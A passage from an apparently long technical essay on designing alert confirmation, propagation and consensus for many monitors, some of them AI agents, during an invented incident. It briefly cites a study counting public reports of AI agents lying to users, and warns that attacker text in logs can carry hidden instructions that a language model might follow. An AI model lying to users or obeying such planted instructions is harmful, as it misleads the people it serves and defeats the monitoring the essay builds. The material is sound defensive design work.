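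Kohli also tried weighting the votes, but the established methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors, even with access to the correct answers. The remaining option is to change the evidence, and a case from satellite tracking suggests how. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a check that computed the same figures by two routes, using different programming languages and data structures. Both routes showed two satellite catalogues contradicting each other about 932 objects, when the correct number was about 220. Both had imported the same list of status codes, in which a code such as "docked" wrongly meant that an object was still in orbit. Rovai then asked three AI models for an independent check, and 72 of the 75 programs they wrote repeated the mistake. People found it by reading the catalogue's documentation.

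The company should therefore use its 120 seconds to check different evidence, such as the scheduler's log and the files on neighbouring machines, before it asks for more opinions on the first monitor's logs. If both support the first alert, a shared misreading of those logs is unlikely to explain it. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing all the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers to find which judges fail together. The company could do the same with logs from past incidents.

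### Whether to wait for another verdict

The company doesn't have to decide in advance how many monitors to use. In sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, it updates the total after each result and stops when the total crosses an upper or lower limit. The limits depend on the error rates the company will accept.

Suppose the company accepts false alarms on at most 0.1% of harmless logs and is willing to miss 5% of incidents. The limits are then about 6.9 and −3.0. With the same ten monitors, the company confirms the incident if two of the first three verdicts are alerts, dismisses it after four negatives in a row, and otherwise asks for another verdict. On average it needs about four verdicts instead of ten, but its detection rate drops from 98.8% to about 97%.

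If the verdicts arrive one at a time, 12 seconds apart, this saves about 70 of the 120 seconds, and roughly 13 machines are affected by the time the incident is contained instead of 15. If all ten monitors can answer at once, it saves work but no time. The calculation also assumes that the monitors' errors are independent, so two alerts from copies of one model shouldn't count as two independent alerts.

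People who set thresholds for real monitors face the same choice. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft monitor that raises an incident when more than 4% of a service's calls have failed over the past 60 minutes. With steady traffic, such a monitor would detect a complete failure in less than three minutes, but it would take half an hour if only 8% of calls were failing. A lower threshold or a shorter period would catch the partial failure sooner, but Chen and colleagues warn that it would probably produce more false alarms, which take engineers' time away from real incidents.

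How long to wait also depends on which action the company is considering. It might slow an account's log-ons on the first alert, but cutting off the fifth site would interrupt work on 2,000 machines, so that needs much stronger evidence. The company can set a separate upper limit for each action and take the mild action while the total is still below the limit for the severe one.

### Reports from people

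Some failures produce no alert. Chen and colleagues studied incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024, and found that people, such as engineers and customers, had reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. This was partly because many of the AI services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and their monitors were often adapted from tools for other kinds of service. But a model can also return a fluent and useless answer without any technical error, and often only the user notices. The monitors may well have improved since the study period ended.

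People were also more reliable than monitors for these services. About 6.6% of the incidents people reported were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those monitors reported. In the other services, monitors did slightly better, with 3.8% false alarms against 4.8% for people. These percentages are shares of reported incidents, so they can't be used as P_F, the fusion formula's term for the chance of an alarm when nothing is wrong.

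User complaints are particularly useful because they don't depend on the monitors' logs or models. If ten AI monitors show that a service is healthy but three users independently report that their files have vanished, the users may have the better evidence. A coordinator should weigh their reports as separate evidence instead of leaving them in a help-desk queue.

People's reports are harder to use than a monitor's alerts, which usually name the service that failed and often link to a troubleshooting guide. Chen and colleagues found that teams had to reassign 14.3% of the AI incidents that people reported because the reports had first gone to the wrong team, and that these incidents took longer to resolve. A form that asks for the time, account and machine would give the company details to match against its alerts.

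Many reports never reach the company. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched public posts of people's conversations with AI systems. Of 183,420 posts that passed a first screening over five months, 698 described distinct incidents of the kind it was looking for, such as an AI agent lying to its user. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, held only a small fraction of these incidents. Most of the posts were of no use, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the conversations were fake.

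### Matching alerts to one incident

Once forty monitors are reporting, the company has to work out which alerts belong together. It can compare when and where they occurred and which accounts or machines they involve, and check whether they share evidence such as an identical file.

*GraphWeaver* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes how Microsoft groups security alerts into incidents for hundreds of thousands of organisations. The system links two alerts from the same organisation if they share one of 17 kinds of evidence and occur within a set time of each other. The limit is 72 hours for an email campaign and 24 hours for a user account or an identical file. For an internet address it is 8 hours, presumably because addresses are reassigned. Further checks remove links that are probably accidental, and each group of linked alerts becomes one incident.

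In the invented case, the forty alerts come from several machines and perhaps several sites, so grouping them by location would split the incident. Grouping by their shared account works better, but legitimate jobs use that account too, and an alert about any of those would join the group. Grouping by the identical script works better still, and would also catch a copy running under a different account at the eighth site. If the copies stopped being identical, the company would instead have to trace them to a common origin in the scheduler's log.

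Links between alerts can form misleading chains. One alert may share an account with a second, which shares an address with a third, though the first and third have nothing in common. Freitas and Gharib call the extreme case a "black hole", in which all of an organisation's alerts start to merge into one incident. They put the accuracy of their links at 99%, based on customer feedback and expert review. Joining 40 alerts takes at least 39 links. At that accuracy, if errors were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the 39 was wrong.

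One of two opposite mistakes the company can make is to merge separate incidents, which may leave one of them unhandled. Suppose an intruder is using the clean-up process's account at the seventh site on the same night, and the company adds the resulting alerts to the same record. It suspends the account, sees the deletions stop and closes the record, while the intruder carries on with another credential. Misattributing evidence can be fatal when the response is a weapon. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter and shot it down.

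If the company records one incident as several, as a triage queue could do with the forty alerts, each record will show only a small problem, and people may not notice that the failure is spreading.

Researchers who compile archives usually prefer splitting records to merging them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which grouped public reports of AI incidents, instructed a language model to keep records apart when in doubt, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate but "a wrong merge erases an incident". An archivist can easily remove a duplicate later. During a live incident, a split does more harm because the failure keeps growing while the responders work separately. The company could avoid choosing between merging and splitting by keeping doubtful cases as separate records, marking them as possibly related and giving them to the same coordinator. It should also record the reason for each link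 so that it can undo a wrong merge.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists two unsolved questions: when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or several. The answers matter a good deal for statistics, but responders can use a rougher test and ask whether one action would contain both failures. For example, if suspending the account stops every copy of the failure, one record is enough.

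A large group of matched alerts doesn't confirm that anything is wrong. Freitas and Gharib's system links alerts without considering whether they are true, so it can group many false alarms into one incident. A high number of alerts is also weak evidence of a failure at some companies. *AlertGuardian* (2026) reports that at one large internet company, more than 70% of systems raised at least 200 alerts a minute on average, and some raised tens of thousands a day without any failure.

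### Scoring how serious the incident is

Severity scoring determines how urgently someone has to act. A company can confirm an alert and match it to the others from the same incident, but still respond too late if it wrongly rates the incident as minor. Scoring severity requires different information from the earlier steps: what the failure can reach, how fast it is growing and whether anyone can undo the damage.

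In the invented case, each of the forty monitors might report that a process has deleted temporary files on one machine, and rate that as low severity. If the incident record uses the average of these scores, or even the highest, the whole incident is rated low severity too, although no monitor has made a mistake. The danger is that the deletions are spreading from machine to machine. The company can see this only by looking at the alerts together, so it has to score the incident again after matching them.

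The score should also account for how far the incident is likely to spread. When the first monitor raises its alert, 4 of the company's 20,000 machines are affected, or 0.02%. Half an hour later, if nobody acts, about 250 will be. A score based on present damage would put the incident in the same slow, low-priority queue as a faulty disk. In Chen and colleagues' data, low-severity incidents took the longest to resolve because engineers left them open. The company should recalculate the score whenever the number of affected machines changes.

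Legal categories don't help much with this. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI incidents have no standard classification, and that laws tend to define serious incidents by the harm already done. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. Those deadlines suit a regulator, but a responder has only minutes and needs to estimate the harm still to come.

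Severity is also separate from confidence, and a single number that mixes them can mislead. With the common-mode errors described above, an alarm from three of the ten monitors had only a 16% chance of being genuine. If it is genuine and the decision takes thirty minutes, about 480 machines will be affected, so the expected number of affected machines is about 77. For an alarm that is 95% certain but can affect at most five machines, the expected number is below five. The less certain alarm needs a responder first, so the incident record should show the probability and the possible damage side by side.

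## Getting the alert to every system that needs it

After confirming the alert, the company should send it first to the scheduler and the account service, then to the monitors at all ten sites. The invented time budget allows ten seconds for sending these messages.

### Three ways to reach 1,000 monitors

The first monitor can send the alert to a hub, which forwards it to the other 999. Alternatively, every monitor can send its findings to every other monitor, or the alert can spread by gossip. The figures in the table are based on assumed times of 1 millisecond for a system to send or receive a message and 0.2 seconds for a round of gossip.

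| Method | Messages | Time | What it survives | Main weakness |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Hub | 1,000 | 1 s | Failure of other monitors | Nothing gets through if the hub fails |
| Everyone to everyone | 999,000 if all report | 2 s | Failure of any one system | Heavy traffic |
| Gossip | About 7,900 | 3.6 s | Failed monitors and lost messages | Errors spread as well as facts |

The hub is the fastest and can keep a list of the monitors that have confirmed receipt. A relay at each site would cut the time to about a tenth of a second, since the hub would send only ten messages and the ten relays would then send a hundred each in parallel. But if a relay failed, its hundred monitors would miss the alert.

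Each monitor can send its reports directly to all 999 others without a hub, but it has to keep their addresses current. The number of messages depends on how many monitors report. If only the forty that raised alerts about the clean-up process reported, they would send about 40,000 messages, and every monitor would receive about forty reports of the same incident.

Gossip began as a way to keep copies of a database consistent, according to *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited (Long Version)* (2023). In its simplest form, each informed system sends the alert to one other system chosen at random in each round. At first, nearly every message reaches a system without the alert, so the number informed doubles each round, and it takes about log₂ n rounds to reach most of n systems. After that, most messages go to systems that already have the alert. Each round misses about 37% (1/e) of the remaining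 systems, so reaching the last few takes about another ln n rounds.

For 1,000 systems, log₂ n + ln n comes to about 17 rounds, or 3.4 seconds. *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph* (Daknama, Panagiotou and Reisser, 2020) calculates the average more exactly and adds about 1.18 rounds, for a total of about 18 rounds, or 3.6 seconds. The paper's distribution implies that about one alert in twenty would need more than 20 rounds. After 14 rounds, about 980 of the 1,000 systems would have the alert, and reaching the last 20 would take the other four rounds.

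*Asymptotically Optimal Randomized Rumor Spreading* (2010) gives the theoretical minimum as n − 1 messages and log₂ n rounds, rounded up, which is 999 messages and 10 rounds for 1,000 monitors. Simple gossip uses about eight times as many messages, but the extra ones make it robust. With only 999, each monitor would receive the alert from exactly one other, so a single failure could cut off every monitor further down the chain.

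Real software usually sends messages to several systems at once. HashiCorp's *Gossip parameters for Consul agent configuration files* gives the default settings for Consul, a program that keeps track of the services on a network. Consul sends gossip messages to three random systems every 200 milliseconds on a local network, and to four every 500 milliseconds on a wide-area network. Reaching 1,000 systems would take about eight rounds (1.6 seconds) on the local network and about seven rounds (3.5 seconds) on the wide-area network.

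Lost messages slow gossip only a little. *Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) uses measurements between 54 sites to estimate that the internet dropped 15.4% of packets at the height of the Slammer worm. At that rate, simple gossip among the 1,000 monitors would need two or three extra rounds, or about half a second. A hub would miss about 150 monitors on its first attempt and have to resend the alert to every monitor that hadn't confirmed it. None of the three methods can cross a partition, a communication break that splits the systems into groups that can't reach each other, though gossip continues within each group.

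Gossip also spreads mistakes. All Things Distributed's *Root Cause* (2008) attributes an outage of Amazon's S3 storage service to a single corrupted bit in internal messages that the servers spread by gossip. Amazon, quoted by Data Center Knowledge, said that a handful of messages were still readable but gave the wrong information about the system's state. Amazon had used checksums, short codes that reveal accidental changes, to protect customers' data but not these messages. The engineers eventually had to stop all communication between the servers and clear the stored state. Normal communication returned almost four hours after they decided to do this. If the company relies on gossip, it also needs a way to stop an alert from spreading.

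Overloaded systems cause a different kind of error, because a system that is slow to process replies from healthy systems may wrongly report that they have failed. *Lifeguard* (Dadgar, Phillips and Currey, 2017) studies this problem in SWIM, a method in which each system regularly contacts another at random and uses gossip to report any that don't reply. In a test with 100 virtual machines, overloading just four led healthy machines to make hundreds of false reports about each other. In the improved version, a system that misses several replies first treats itself as the possible cause and waits longer before reporting that another has failed. Over a large set of experiments, false reports fell from 339,002 to 5,193, while the typical time to detect a real failure stayed at about 12 seconds. A monitor in the invented company could likewise include its own load in each alert, so that others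 could treat alerts from overloaded monitors with more caution.

For 1,000 monitors under one owner, the best arrangement is probably a hub with gossip running alongside it. The hub reaches nearly every monitor within a second and records which ones haven't replied, and gossip takes over if the hub fails. Each alert needs an identifier so that monitors can discard duplicates.

### Where the delay comes from

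Distance sets a minimum delay that software cannot reduce. Light travels through optical fibre at about 204,000 kilometres a second, according to *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018), so a message needs about 49 milliseconds to cover 10,000 kilometres. For comparison, São Paulo and London are 9,514 kilometres apart, according to *Optical Wireless Satellite Networks versus Optical Fiber Terrestrial Networks* (2021).

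Real messages take longer because cables and routes are rarely straight. *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (2015) found that even the quickest replies typically took 3.2 times as long as light would need in a vacuum. Over 10,000 kilometres, that would be about 107 milliseconds each way. For web pages, looking up the server's address added 7.4 times the speed-of-light minimum, and opening the connection added another 3.4 times. Monitors that keep a connection open to the hub avoid both delays.

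Bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second, hardly matters for short alerts. The hub could send 1,000 copies of a one-kilobyte alert over a gigabit connection in about 8 milliseconds. If it attached 50 megabytes of logs to each copy, sending them would take 400 seconds, which is longer than the company allows for the decision.

Queueing delays are harder to predict because they rise steeply as a system nears full capacity. In the standard model, messages arrive at random, one system handles them in order, and handling times vary randomly around an average s. If the system is busy a fraction ρ of the time, a message spends s/(1 − ρ) there on average, including the wait. If s is 1 millisecond, that is 2 milliseconds when the system is busy half the time, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The wait grows because messages arrive in bursts, and a nearly full system has little spare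 time between bursts to clear the backlog.

An incident pushes the hub towards that limit just when delay matters most, because monitors raise more alerts, responders ask more questions and systems that get no reply resend their messages. Suppose the hub can handle 1,000 messages a second and normally receives 800, so that each takes about 5 milliseconds on average. If the incident adds 190 a second, the average rises to 100 milliseconds once the queue settles. If it adds 300, the queue grows by 100 messages every second, and after a minute a new alert waits six seconds behind 6,000 others.

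More capacity would help, but it is usually cheaper to let urgent alerts go first. An alert at the front of the queue waits only for the message the hub is already handling, even if thousands of routine reports are waiting behind it. The company should also limit how often monitors resend unanswered messages, because delays will otherwise trigger more resends, which will lengthen the delays. Urgent alerts need a limit too, since an attacker who could mark messages as urgent could otherwise fill the front of the queue.

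Language models add a delay that older alarm systems didn't have. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes AI agents that help protect a mobile operator's core network. Handling one event takes a few seconds from start to finish, by the article's own measurements. To keep the load down, a simple statistical program checks the data first and passes only unusual cases to the language models.

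A delay of a few seconds is acceptable if it happens once, but not if it happens in every round of gossip. If every monitor spent two seconds reading the alert with a language model before passing it on, each round would last 2.2 seconds instead of 0.2, and 18 rounds would take about 40 seconds. The clean-up process doubles only every five minutes, so the delay would add about one affected machine. If a failure doubled every ten seconds, the delay would multiply the number of affected machines by about twelve. Monitors should therefore run a quick check, pass the alert on and read it properly afterwards.

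### How much an alert should contain

The shortest useful alert is a verdict, such as "runaway process at the fifth site". It fits in a few dozen bytes, but the receiver can only accept it or ignore it. A summary might take a kilobyte and list the time, the machines, the account and a fingerprint of the script, which is a short code calculated from its contents. Every other monitor can use the fingerprint to search its own machines for the same file. The raw logs may take 50 megabytes, but they let a receiver repeat the whole analysis and perhaps find a common-mode error that a verdict would hide, such as the first monitor misreading the log format.

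Including more information in an alert also creates risks. Microsoft's *Confidence in the Cloud* cites the S3 outage as a reason to put less information in each message, because anything extra can be corrupted. Logs may also contain text written by an attacker, and a language model that reads it may follow instructions hidden there.

A good compromise is to send the summary with links to the raw evidence. In InfoQ's example, one agent asks another to write a rule for detecting a new pattern. The message includes the names of both agents, the task, a novelty score of 0.92 and a deadline of 90 seconds. It identifies the affected equipment by a link, so the second agent fetches only the details it needs, and the server that holds them can check whether that agent has permission. But a link stops working if responders disconnect the machine it points to, so the company should copy the important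 logs into the incident record before it isolates anything.

Systems from different suppliers need an agreed format. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard for describing threats, and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a standard for exchanging those descriptions over the web. For the clean-up process, a STIX message could contain an indicator, which gives the script's fingerprint to look for, and a sighting, which records that the fifth site found it on three machines shortly before two o'clock. The message could also give a confidence score from 0 to 100.

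OpenC2 (Open Command and Control) covers the next step by standardising instructions. Each command has an action, a target and optional details. For example, a command might give "contain" as the action and a machine's name as the target, limit the containment to an hour and request a reply when the action is complete. The format makes the instruction clear, but the receiver still has to check whether the sender is allowed to give it.

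STIX and TAXII are better suited to sharing knowledge between firms than to meeting a ten-second deadline inside one company. In TAXII 2.1, receivers have to request new entries from a server. A monitor that checked once a minute would receive the entry about the process 30 seconds late on average, so the company should send urgent alerts directly and use TAXII for the fuller description.

### False and forged alerts

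An attacker who can send alerts can use the company's own defences to harm it. For example, a false alert that the payroll account is spreading the failure might cause the account service to suspend that account. The usual protection is a digital signature, a code that the sender calculates from the message with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the message came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed it since. A timestamp inside the signed message also lets receivers reject a genuine but old alert that an attacker resends.

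But a signature doesn't prove that the claim is true. An intruder who controls a monitor can use its key to sign false alerts, and a monitor that hasn't been compromised can misread a log and sign the mistaken result. Checksums have a similar limit. They would have caught S3's corrupted bit if it changed after a server had calculated the checksum, but a server that already held the wrong information would have sent it with a valid checksum.

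Costa and colleagues designed Vigilante so that receivers wouldn't have to trust the sender. Its self-certifying alerts contain what a receiver needs to reproduce the attack. Some computers act as detectors by running a copy of the vulnerable program while tracking all data that arrives from the network. If the program is about to run that data as instructions, the detector stops it and searches recent messages for the one responsible. For Slammer, the 457-byte alert identified Microsoft's database program, included the 376-byte message the worm had sent, and specified where in that message to find the address the worm used to take control.

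The receiver replaces that address with the address of a harmless test function and sends the altered message to a copy of its own program inside an isolated virtual machine. If the test function runs, an attacker could run other code the same way, so the program is vulnerable regardless of who sent the alert. The receiver then suspends the real program, works out which messages would trigger the same fault and installs a filter to block them.

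Checking an alert took 10 milliseconds for Slammer and 75 for Code Red. In a chain of five computers, the last confirmed the alert 79 milliseconds after Slammer reached the first. The same process took about three seconds for Code Red, mostly because the detector needed longer to prepare the alert.

These checks also make it hard to flood the network with false alerts. Computers pass on only alerts they have confirmed, ignore repeats and limit how many they will check from each neighbour. Costa and colleagues simulated 500,000 computers, 1,000 of which served as relays. When one in every thousand vulnerable computers was a detector, fewer than 5% of the others became infected, even if infected computers kept sending false alerts. This held for the Slammer, Code Red and Blaster worms. Once a worm reached a detector, the alert took about 2.5 seconds to reach nearly every vulnerable computer.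 Protection was weaker and less predictable in simulations where checking an alert took one second instead of a tenth of a second.

Vigilante can prove only that a particular message can take over a particular program. It would miss some attacks, such as those that work only when parts of the program happen to run in a certain order. It also couldn't produce an alert for the clean-up process, which logs on with valid credentials and exploits no vulnerability. The company could still use the same idea by attaching the script to the alert. Each site would run the script on an isolated machine with dummy files and a dummy account, and check whether it deleted the files and tried to log on elsewhere.

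An AI agent's misbehavior is harder to reproduce because the same model can respond differently to the same input. If an agent repeated its misconduct in one of every twenty attempts, a receiver that tried five times would see nothing wrong 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Each attempt might also take several seconds, far longer than the checking times at which Vigilante worked well. A log that the agent cannot alter, such as the account service's record of what the agent did, is probably better evidence than a replay.

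### How many systems to tell

*Cooperative Automated worm Response and Detection ImmuNe ALgorithm(CARDINAL) inspired by T-cell Immunity* (Kim, Wilson and colleagues, 2010) describes a system, CARDINAL, that limits how far uncertain alerts travel. It borrows from the immune system, in which cells that recognise a threat multiply. A computer that detects a possible worm alerts more of its peers if the threat is severe, the evidence is strong or the infection is growing quickly. It chooses these peers at random from the computers it could infect. It uses the same evidence to decide how strongly to respond itself, so it may block a port when it is confident of a severe attack, but only keep a log or slow connections when it is less sure.

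A peer that receives the alert but finds no sign of the worm sends it to fewer others. Suppose a monitor sends a false alert to ten peers, and each monitor that finds nothing passes it on to one other monitor only half the time. About 20 monitors will receive the alert before it dies out. If each one sent it to three others regardless of what it found, the alert would soon reach all 1,000 monitors. Sending fewer alerts also keeps the defenders' own messages from overloading the network.

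Early in a real incident, most systems have no evidence of their own. When the first monitor reports the clean-up process, at most four of the 1,000 monitors have an affected machine, and the rest would all help to suppress the alert. CARDINAL partly allows for this by making a computer that has received an alert react more readily if it later sees the same threat. Kim, Wilson and colleagues presented only a blueprint, without test results, so nobody knows how well this compensates.

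The company would do better to send short alerts to every monitor and let severity and certainty determine how each one responds, since a few thousand small messages cost very little. CARDINAL's limit makes more sense when reading an alert is expensive. If all 1,000 monitors were AI agents and each spent ten cents investigating every alert it received, 200 false alarms would cost the company $20,000 each day.

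## Settling who decides, and how many systems must agree

Once the alert reaches the systems that can act on it, a person or software has to choose an action. The invented time budget allows five minutes for this, most of it probably spent waiting for a person. Software could make the same choice in about a second, but only if the company has worked out in advance which systems may decide and what they should do when they can't reach each other.

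### One coordinator, a vote or standing authority

The simplest arrangement is to let one coordinator decide. Because it holds the incident record, it can determine that suspending the account would make cutting off the fifth site unnecessary, and it won't order both. It can also act without waiting for other systems to agree. But if the coordinator fails, no decision gets made, and an intruder who takes it over can give orders to every responder.

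The company could instead have seven systems vote and act when four agree. A single broken or compromised voter then can't force or block a decision. Voting needn't take long, because the seven can answer at the same time and the company can act as soon as four agree. Ordinary programs can vote in a fraction of a second, while AI agents that read the evidence first might take ten seconds. But seven voters built on the same model may be little more reliable than one.

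With standing authority, each monitor acts on its own findings, within limits. This requires no messages, so it works even when the network is down, but it produces more wrong actions. Suppose each of the 1,000 monitors examines one harmless log a day and raises a false alarm on 1% of them. If any monitor could suspend the account alone, there would be about ten wrongful suspensions a day. Under the three-of-ten rule from the confirmation step, there would be about one every nine days, or about five a day if the monitors shared the common-mode error described there. Monitors acting alone can also undo each other's work. For example, one might suspend the account and another might restore it after seeing jobs fail.

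The company can combine the three. A few servers choose the coordinator and keep copies of the incident record, the coordinator makes most decisions, and each monitor has standing authority to take some mild actions. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) notes that large systems with a single leader typically use a separate group of servers to choose the leader and store information that must survive its failure. Such a group typically has five servers, so the company doesn't need all 1,000 monitors to vote.

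### Why nobody can guarantee agreement

Agreement here means that every system acts on the same decision. That decision can still be wrong.

The two generals problem shows that two systems can't be certain of acting together if any message between them may be lost. In it, two armies will win only if they attack together, but the enemy may capture their messengers. In the invented company, suppose the account service plans to close the misused account at 2:20, while the scheduler moves the legitimate jobs to a new account. If only the account service acts, the legitimate jobs stop, and if only the scheduler does, the clean-up process keeps spreading through the old account.

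The account service proposes 2:20, but it can't safely act until the scheduler confirms that it received the proposal. The scheduler can't safely act until it gets a reply showing that its confirmation arrived. No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose some exchange of messages did work, and take the shortest one. Both systems would still have to act if its last message were lost, so they don't need that message. Removing it leaves a shorter exchange that also works, which is a contradiction.

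Sending several copies of each message makes failure unlikely if the losses are independent. At the 15.4% loss rate estimated for the internet during the Slammer worm, all five copies of a message would be lost about once in 11,500 attempts. But a cut cable could stop all five. Removing the need to act at the same moment is better. The scheduler can move the jobs first, and the account service can close the old account once it receives confirmation. A lost message then delays containment but doesn't stop the legitimate jobs.

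Agreement also can't be guaranteed if one system might stop and messages, though they always arrive, can take any length of time. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved this. In its model, each system starts with a 0 or a 1, which could stand for leaving the account alone or suspending it. All working systems that decide must choose the same value, and both values must be possible outcomes. No system lies, and at most one stops, but the systems have no shared clocks and can't tell whether a silent system has stopped or is only slow. Under these conditions, every procedure has at least one possible run in which the systems never decide.

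The proof first shows that some starting position leaves the outcome open. Suppose the starting values always fixed the outcome. Changing those values one system at a time turns a start that ends in 0 into one that ends in 1, so somewhere along the way two starts differ in only one system's value but end differently. If that system stops before sending anything, the others can't tell the two starts apart and must reach the same outcome in both, which is a contradiction.

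The proof then shows that the outcome can stay undecided forever. Whichever message is due next, some order of events delivers it and leaves the outcome undecided. Otherwise the outcome would depend on one step by one system, and if that system stopped responding, the others couldn't determine whether it had taken the step. Repeating the argument for each message gives a sequence of events in which every message eventually arrives but the systems never reach a decision.

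This rules out only a guarantee that the systems will finish. Fischer and colleagues say that practical solutions remain possible, for example under more realistic assumptions about timing. Most software uses timeouts. If a system hasn't replied within a second, say, the others carry on without it. A timeout will sometimes treat a slow system as dead, so a careful design uses it to decide when to try again and never as proof that a system has stopped. In Raft, which Ongaro and Ousterhout designed, late messages and faulty clocks can prevent the servers from making decisions for a while, but can't make them record conflicting ones.

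A one-second timeout adds about 0.2% to the number of machines affected by the clean-up process, and a sixty-second timeout adds about 15%. But overloaded systems reply slowly, so with the shorter timeout the company might keep replacing healthy coordinators just when it needed a decision.

No decision in an incident should therefore depend on every system agreeing. Each decision needs a deadline and a default action that takes effect if the deadline passes without a decision. The choice of default matters a lot, because systems are most likely to miss the deadline when the evidence is unclear.

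### How many voters can fail

A *quorum* is the number of systems that must agree before a decision counts. It is usually a majority, because any two majorities share at least one voter. With seven voters, a majority is four. If four have already decided to suspend the account, any other group of four includes at least one of them, which has a record of the decision and can prevent the group from deciding the opposite. The voters can still reach a decision if three of the seven crash, because the remaining four form a majority. In general, surviving f crashes takes 2f + 1 voters.

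Compromised voters are harder to deal with. A compromised server might send one system a vote for the suspension and another a vote against it, which computer scientists call a Byzantine fault. If three of the seven voters may be compromised, the company can't count on more than four replies, because those three may also stay silent. Two groups of four may have only one voter in common, and if that voter is compromised, it can vote for opposite decisions in the two groups.

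If at most two of seven voters lie, the company can wait for five replies. Any two groups of five share at least three voters, and at least one of those is honest. In general, with n voters and at most f liars, the company can wait for n − f replies, and any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f voters. For at least one shared voter to be honest, n − 2f must be greater than f, so the company needs at least 3f + 1 voters.

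| Voters | Crashes survived | Quorum for crashes | Liars survived | Quorum for liars |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

Digital signatures prevent a dishonest voter from forging other voters' messages, but they don't remove the 3f + 1 limit when messages can take any length of time. A trusted coordinator that counts the votes itself needs fewer voters. If all the honest voters reply in time, four honest votes outnumber three false ones. But the company then depends on the coordinator again, because a compromised one could announce any result.

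Raft protects only against crashes and lost or delayed messages. Five servers running it would be enough for an accident like the clean-up process. If the company thought an intruder might control two of the voting servers, it would need at least seven servers and a different method. Neither setup is enough if all the voters are copies of one AI model and are all misled by the same log, because each setup tolerates at most two faulty servers.

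### When the network splits

During a partition, the company must choose between consistency, where every part of the network works from the same decisions, and availability, where every part can still make decisions. Computer scientists call this the CAP theorem. Suppose the fifth site loses contact with the other nine. Under a majority rule, the nine can carry on, but the fifth site can't order anything that needs a vote, even though the failure is spreading there. If the fifth site is allowed to act alone, it can respond, but it might restore an account that the coordinator has just suspended.

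The company can make this choice separately for each action. Suppose the partition lasts thirty minutes, and the fifth site's machines accept stored credentials while the account service is out of reach. If nobody there can act, the number of affected machines grows 64-fold. If each monitor has standing authority to limit log-ons on its own machines, and this halves the rate of spread, the number grows only 8-fold. Mild, local actions should therefore remain available during a partition, but actions that affect other sites should wait for the majority. The two sides may have imposed different restrictions by the time the connection returns. The safest course is to keep the stricter ones until the coordinator has compared the records.

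A response can also cause a partition. If each of the five voting servers is at a different site and the coordinator cuts off three sites, the two servers still connected are no longer a majority and can't approve any further action, including reconnecting the other three. Before isolating a site, the coordinator should check how many voting servers would remain connected, and someone should have a way to restore the connections by hand.

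### How two coordinators arise

Suppose the coordinator at the first site freezes for twenty seconds because its machine is overloaded. The other servers receive no messages from it, treat it as failed and choose a new coordinator at the third site. The new coordinator suspends the account. The old coordinator then recovers with no record of its replacement, and it sends the account service a command to restore the account because legitimate jobs are failing.

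Raft prevents this by dividing time into numbered terms. To become leader, a server starts a new term and requests votes from the others. Each server votes at most once in a term, and a candidate needs a majority to win, so no term can have two leaders. If several candidates split the vote, the term ends without a leader and another election follows. Each server waits a random time before requesting votes, which makes repeated ties unlikely.

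Every message carries its sender's term number. If the frozen coordinator led term 4 and its replacement leads term 5, the other servers reject the old coordinator's orders, and it steps down when it receives the higher number in their replies. The account service isn't one of the five servers, so it has to store the highest term number it has received and reject orders with a lower one. It might still carry out the old coordinator's orders if it hasn't yet received a message from the new one. To prevent that, the company can require a majority of the five servers to record each order before the coordinator sends it to the account service.

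The new coordinator also needs a record of what the old one has done. In Raft, servers do not vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than their own. The winner's log therefore contains every entry that a majority had recorded, including any order to suspend the account.

Another protection is a lease, which gives one system the right to act as coordinator for a fixed time, such as ten seconds, and which the holder has to keep renewing. A coordinator that can't renew its lease must stop giving orders when it expires, and the other systems wait until then to appoint a replacement. After a crash, the company may have no coordinator for ten seconds, which adds about 2% to the number of machines affected by the clean-up process.

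Leases depend on clocks that run at nearly the same speed, so the others should wait slightly longer than ten seconds. A coordinator might also check that its lease is valid, freeze for fifteen seconds and then send its order after the lease has expired. The company should therefore put term numbers on orders even if it uses leases.

It would be sensible to use existing, well-tested software for all this. Ongaro and Ousterhout complain that real versions of Paxos, the older standard method, differ so much from the published one that its proofs have little value in practice. They designed Raft to be easier to understand, and of 43 students who learned both methods, 33 did better on questions about Raft. An engineer repairing the voting servers during an incident would probably also benefit from a method that is easier to understand.

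### Which actions need agreement

An action needs agreement if a mistake could do serious harm, or if systems could interfere with each other by taking it separately. Most early actions in an incident meet neither condition. For example, if two monitors search for the same script, they only waste a little effort.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the script, save the logs | Extra load | Any monitor |
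| Limit the account's log-ons | Some jobs run late | Any monitor |
| Pause the process on one machine | One job runs late | The monitor for that machine |
| Suspend the account | All its jobs stop | The coordinator |
| Cut off the fifth site | 2,000 machines lose contact with the rest | The coordinator, with a person's approval |
| Wipe the affected machines | Files lost permanently | A person |

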